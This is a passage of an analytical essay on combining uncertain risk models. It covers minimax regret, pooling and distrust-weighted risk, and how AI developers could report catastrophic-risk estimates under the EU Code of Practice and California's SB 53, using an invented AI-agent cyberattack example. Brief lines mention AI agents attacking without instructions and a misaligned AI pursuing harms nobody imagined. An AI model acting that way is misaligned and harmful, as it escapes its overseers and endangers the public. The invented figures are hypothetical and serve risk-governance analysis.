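Minimax regret depends on the extremes of the set, so one unusual generator can determine the decision. With a third estimate of 90%, the rule would justify spending up to 45 on the precaution, whatever the other two estimates were. Pooling is also sensitive to outliers. The same third estimate would raise the average to 38%. The geometric mean of the odds is more sensitive to very low estimates, and a third estimate of one in a billion would cut it from 1.8% to 0.007%.

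An extreme model can lead a cautious decision rule to favour weaker action against the risk. Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, compared ways of choosing a climate target using ten combinations of five integrated assessment models and two damage functions. Maximin, the most cautious rule, gave a looser target than averaging, mainly because one model, AIM, projects such high costs for cutting emissions that the worst case was an expensive climate policy.

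The best response is to remove each generator in turn and repeat the calculation. If the choice stays the same each time, it doesn't depend on any single generator. In the example with two estimates, the precaution stops being worthwhile once the 25% estimate is removed. The decision then depends on whether that estimate belongs in the set, which people can argue about directly.

### Who chooses the generators

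Whoever decides which generators are credible enough to include can steer the result. Manski accepts that the choice is subjective, but wants plausible theory and available data to constrain it. He assigns this choice to researchers and leaves society to decide which outcomes it values. Pooling has the same problem, since leaving a generator out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Manski says openly that decision theory of this kind deals only with possibilities that somebody has listed. Ghirri and colleagues try to go further by allowing for the chance that every model in the set is wrong. Their method also considers probabilities that no model supports, but penalizes them more the further they are from the nearest model. For a single model that gives probability p to a loss of L, the risk is then as bad as a certain cost of

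(1/λ) ln(1 − p + p e^(λL))

where λ (lambda) measures how much the decision-maker distrusts the model. Take the sceptics' 0.1% and a loss of 100. With λ close to zero, the risk is equivalent to a cost of 0.1. It is equivalent to 2.8 if λ is 0.05 and to 10.6 if λ is 0.07. A sceptic with enough doubt about their own model would therefore pay 5 for the precaution.

In the climate study, more distrust led to stricter targets, and high levels of distrust led to net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. But λ has no natural value, and in the example a small change in λ reverses the decision. Ghirri and colleagues therefore report results for a wide range of values.

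### The probability behind a decision

A Bayesian will object that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Anyone who cares only about the expected cost and pays 5 to prevent a loss of 100 acts as if the loss had a probability of at least 5%. It would be more honest to state the probability and defend it.

Manski replies that probabilities inferred from people's choices need not describe what anyone believes about the world. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose choices satisfy certain axioms behave as if they were maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities, but those probabilities only summarize the choices. Buying the precaution shows that a person is willing to act, but it gives nobody else a reason to think that the risk is above 5%.

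The Bayesian has a stronger point about consistency. Suppose the precaution costs 14, so the minimax regret choice is to do nothing. Then a treaty that would also prevent the loss becomes available. It would cost 20 if the low estimate is right but only 4 if the high one is, because other countries would share the expense in that case. The largest regrets become 13.9 for the precaution, 19.9 for the treaty and 21 for doing nothing. The precaution is now the minimax regret choice, even though the only change was the addition of an option that is not chosen. Someone who minimizes expected cost with fixed probabilities would never switch between two options because a third was added. People who use minimax regret should therefore settle the list of options before they calculate, and check whether adding or removing one changes the answer.

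## What a report on AI risk can say about its models

Readers can compare estimates, pool them or calculate regret only if forecasters publish each estimate and explain how they reached it. Under rules in Europe and California, developers of the most capable AI systems now report on catastrophic risk. Neither set of rules requires them to show how an estimate would change with a different generator.

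### What the rules require

Developers can choose to sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, signatories describe how the harm could happen, model the risk, and estimate its probability and severity. Before they put an AI model on the market, they send the EU's AI Office a report with the results, their reasons for the estimates, and their assumptions about how people will use the AI model.

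The Code also accepts estimates expressed as ratings, such as "moderate" or "critical", instead of numbers. If a developer uses "moderate" for any probability between 1% and 10%, generators that give 1.5% and 9% would produce the same rating. The AI Office could not tell from that rating that the choice of generator changes the probability sixfold.

Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" modelling methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the term and that specialists have not agreed on a definition. The Code's modelling measure does not require a second generator. If running several became accepted practice, though, the "state-of-the-art" wording would arguably then require it.

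The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies most strictly to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, but it does not require a probability.

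SB 53's definition also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If smaller harms can build up to an AI catastrophe, as the accumulative account holds, much of the danger would fall outside that definition. A developer could comply fully with the law without ever assessing this kind of buildup.

Developers have mostly reported what their systems can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that public attempts to estimate risk were largely limited to measuring capabilities. They argue that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, because it leaves out who would misuse the system, against whom, and with what result. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described existing practice as a mixture of capability tests, qualitative arguments for safety and scattered quantitative studies. Estimating one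 risk under several threat models would go well beyond current practice.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely it is that AI agents will carry out a cyberattack on payment companies that causes over $1 billion in damage. Its analysts assume that criminals set agents to work on 20 such attacks a year. Each attack has three stages, the agents have a 20% chance of passing each one, and one successful attack in ten causes that much damage. If the stages are independent, the yearly probability is

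1 − (1 − 0.2³ × 0.1)²⁰ = 1.6%

The analysts then change one assumption at a time. Agents that are good at one stage may also be good at the next, so in a second generator those that pass a stage have a 50% chance at the one after it. In a third, the stages are independent, but the companies share a supplier through which damage can spread, so half of successful attacks cost over $1 billion. The developer and all the figures are invented, but a report could look like this:

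| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | One cyberattack by AI agents, without meaningful human oversight, that causes over $1 billion in property damage |
| Horizon | The year 2027 |
| Policy assumption | Companies and governments keep their present defences and add none |
| Result with separate stages | 1.6% |
| Result with linked stages | 9.5% |
| Result with a shared supplier | 7.7% |
| Result with linked stages and a shared supplier | 40% |
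| Previous release, separate stages | 0.8%, because analysts then counted 10 attacks a year |
| Tested | Success at each stage, on simulated networks |
| Partly tested | Number of attacks, from incomplete incident reports |
| Untested | Link between stages; share of attacks that cost over $1 billion |
| How the generators are related | One team built all four from the same tests and incident reports |
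| Routes left out | Help from company insiders; agents that attack without instructions; many small attacks that add up |
| Meaning of the range | Differences among four generators, not a confidence interval |

The outcome must be defined in this much detail because small differences in wording can change which events count. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the AI model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which criminals directed every step would not qualify, however much it cost.

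The policy assumption should also cover what competitors do. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting where the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern developers that consider going further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. If a similar system is already on sale, one more may add little risk even when the total is high. A report that gives only the added risk should therefore state the baseline.

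If a report names the generator beside each result and changes one assumption at a time, readers can see that linking the stages adds 7.9 points and the shared supplier adds 6.1. But making both changes together adds 38 points, far more than the 14 from adding their separate effects, because more attacks succeed and each success is more likely to be very costly. Analysts should therefore report important combinations too.

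The 40% result also shows why it is risky to treat a range as a confidence interval. An analyst who had stopped after three generators would have reported a range of 1.6% to 9.5%. The fourth generator combined assumptions in a new way but used no new data. All four use the same tests and incident reports, so an error in either would shift all the estimates.

Readers need the previous release because new data can change an estimate as much as a new model can, as Pui and colleagues found for the NGFS scenarios. Here the 1.6% is double the earlier figure only because the analysts found more attacks. The Code requires signatories to keep a dated log of changes to their risk management frameworks, and they could do the same for their estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and the analysts' confidence in it. With this record, the analysts can see which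 assumptions to revise when a more capable AI model or a new kind of attack appears.

If a report lists the untested parts of its model, readers can see which test to ask for next. Here the analysts need to test the whole attack, because testing each stage separately cannot show whether the stages are linked. In 200 attempts on a simulated network, they would expect 10 successes if the stages are linked and one or two if the stages are independent.

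Some of these details could help attackers. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its raw parameter values, which can be more sensitive. The developer could publish the four generators and their results, and give the success rates only to regulators. SB 53 lets developers redact information for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons permit.

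### Routes that no generator covers

Any list of routes to catastrophe is likely to be incomplete, and workshop participants warned that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to lengthen the list. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. One group writes detailed stories to move events from the third category to the second. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often each event would happen and what it would cost.

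Insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A US government programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material over central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. It specified the wind and the affected area but did not ask for a probability.

In the proposal, an agency adds the results to estimates for events that have already happened:

expected yearly loss = Σₖ λₖξₖ

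λₖ (here a frequency, not the distrust it stood for in the climate study) is how many times a year event k is likely to happen, and ξₖ (xi) is its average cost. An imagined attack with a frequency of 1% a year and a cost of $2 billion adds $20 million. Analysts who study only past events might still have thought of it, say with a probability of 25%. On average, they would miss the other 75%, or $15 million a year. The agency publishes the story and the revised total, then commissions another story.

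Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to restrain both alarm and complacency. Writers can imagine the worst without having to defend its probability, and underwriters can more easily judge a story far-fetched if they didn't write it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. They also assume in their model that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. If every underwriter underestimated how far damage could spread, the total would be too low, and nobody could measure the error without a catastrophe.

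The risks in detailed stories are also hard to add up. There is almost no chance that a bomb will go off at one particular street corner on one particular Tuesday, so an underwriter who priced only that event would add almost nothing to the total. Pricing all radioactive attacks on cities would give a more useful number, but the next story might describe another such attack, and the agency would then count the same risk twice. To avoid this, it would first have to define categories that do not overlap.

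The method can show that an earlier list was incomplete, but not how much is still missing. After twenty new stories have been found, there could still be two undiscovered routes or two thousand. Carpenter and colleagues leave unimagined events out of their estimate and warn that people who have worked through many stories may become overconfident about the rest.

An agency could roughly estimate how many routes its list is missing with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch a sample, mark and release the animals, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second sample. If two teams each wrote 20 stories, each about a different route, and 10 routes appeared in both sets, the same arithmetic would suggest about 40 routes in all, of which the teams had found 30. But teams with similar training would tend to think of the same routes, which would make the list look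 more complete than it was. The estimate of 10 missing routes would therefore be better read as a minimum.

Attackers could learn from published stories. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might favour harmful actions that people had not imagined, so some stories should stay private. A public report can still name the routes its authors know they left out, as the invented example does, but it should not give a number for routes nobody has thought of.

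### Agreement about safeguards

Models that differ on the size of a risk might still agree on safeguards, as Jackson and colleagues hope, but this has not been shown. The invented example shows when they would agree. Suppose the developer can check its customers more carefully, which would halve the number of attacks, or the payment companies can set up a backup supplier, which would stop damage from spreading.

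| Generator | No new safeguard | Customer checks | Backup supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Linked stages | 9.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Shared supplier | 7.7% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Linked stages and shared supplier | 40% | 22% | 9.5% |

The first two generators give risk estimates that differ sixfold, but in both, customer checks help more than a backup supplier. This is weak evidence for customer checks, because neither generator includes the spread of damage that a backup supplier would prevent. The other two generators include it, and in them the backup supplier helps more.

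Agreement should be even less common between different threat models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches safeguards to the features of a risk, such as customer checks and stronger security for deliberate misuse, or mapping how AI agents interact for harm that arises from those interactions. Customer checks would do little about agents that attack without anyone's instructions. Chin also cites one paper that argues research on catastrophe from superintelligence should be a significant priority, and another that argues for putting resources into the risks of less advanced software first.

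Predictions from ecosystem models that fitted the same data often differed on whether an intervention would help or harm a species. Results from the two frameworks in *Two Lenses on Climate Risk* also differed on whether announcing a climate policy early reduces the economic damage. AI risk analysts should therefore check whether a ranking holds across their generators and report any reversal.

When the ranking holds, someone who has already decided to pay for one of two equally expensive safeguards can choose between them using the ranking alone. But it doesn't show whether either is worth the money, or whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the system.

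Those decisions depend on the size of the risk. Suppose a regulator allowed a yearly probability of at most 5%. With customer checks, the developer would pass under three of the generators but fail under the fourth, which puts the probability at 22%. Jackson and colleagues note that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas lower bounds or the direction of an effect may be enough for choosing safeguards.

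Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets a maximum probability. SB 53 does set a minimum size of harm, so if one generator estimates the damage from an attack at $800 million and another at $1.3 billion, only the second estimate counts as a catastrophe under the law. Under the Code, signatories define their own risk levels, mainly by what an AI model can do. Touzet and colleagues outline a stricter system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

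Regulators can also set requirements that don't depend on a probability. Touzet and colleagues studied five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They doubt that developers can yet give such guarantees about AI systems, whose inner workings are formed in training rather than designed part by part. But requiring payment companies to have a backup supplier would need no guarantee about the AI.

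### Objections to publishing a range

Readers who see 1.6% and 40% for the same risk may conclude that nobody knows anything and do nothing. This is a stronger objection to reporting the range under SB 53, which requires developers to publish their assessments but does not make release depend on an acceptable result. Under the Code, a developer may release an AI model only after judging the risk acceptable with a safety margin that takes uncertainty into account, so a wider range should make release harder. A report can best answer the objection by printing the effects of safeguards next to the range. Customer checks cut the risk by 44% to 50% in all four generators, and a reader can use that result without deciding which generator is right.

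Report writers can also choose generators that produce the estimates they want. Jackson and colleagues warn that AI developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present low estimates. A company that sells protection against cyberattacks would have an incentive to present high ones. Either could include several near copies of a favourite generator to make that generator's result look typical.

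A developer could publish its list of generators before running them, then explain why it dropped any. Outsiders should be able to add to the list. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge or extend them. The paper cautions that an evaluator should not also sell services to the developer it audits. These measures would not catch a developer that tried its generators in private before announcing the list.

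SB 53 may discourage some selective reporting, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer that ran four generators and published only the lowest result might have to defend that choice. But fear of liability can lead developers to withhold alarming results, and workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks in good faith.

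Finally, a table can make a crude generator look as credible as a well-tested one. Reports can reduce this problem by stating the evidence for each generator and dropping those that the evidence contradicts. If the agents completed the simulated attack only once in 200 attempts, that result would be nearly 900 times as probable with separate stages as with linked ones, so the analysts could remove both generators that link them. No safe test would show how far damage from a real attack would spread, but the analysts could at least find out how many payment companies use the same supplier. If that were the only evidence for the 7.7%, the report should state this beside the number.
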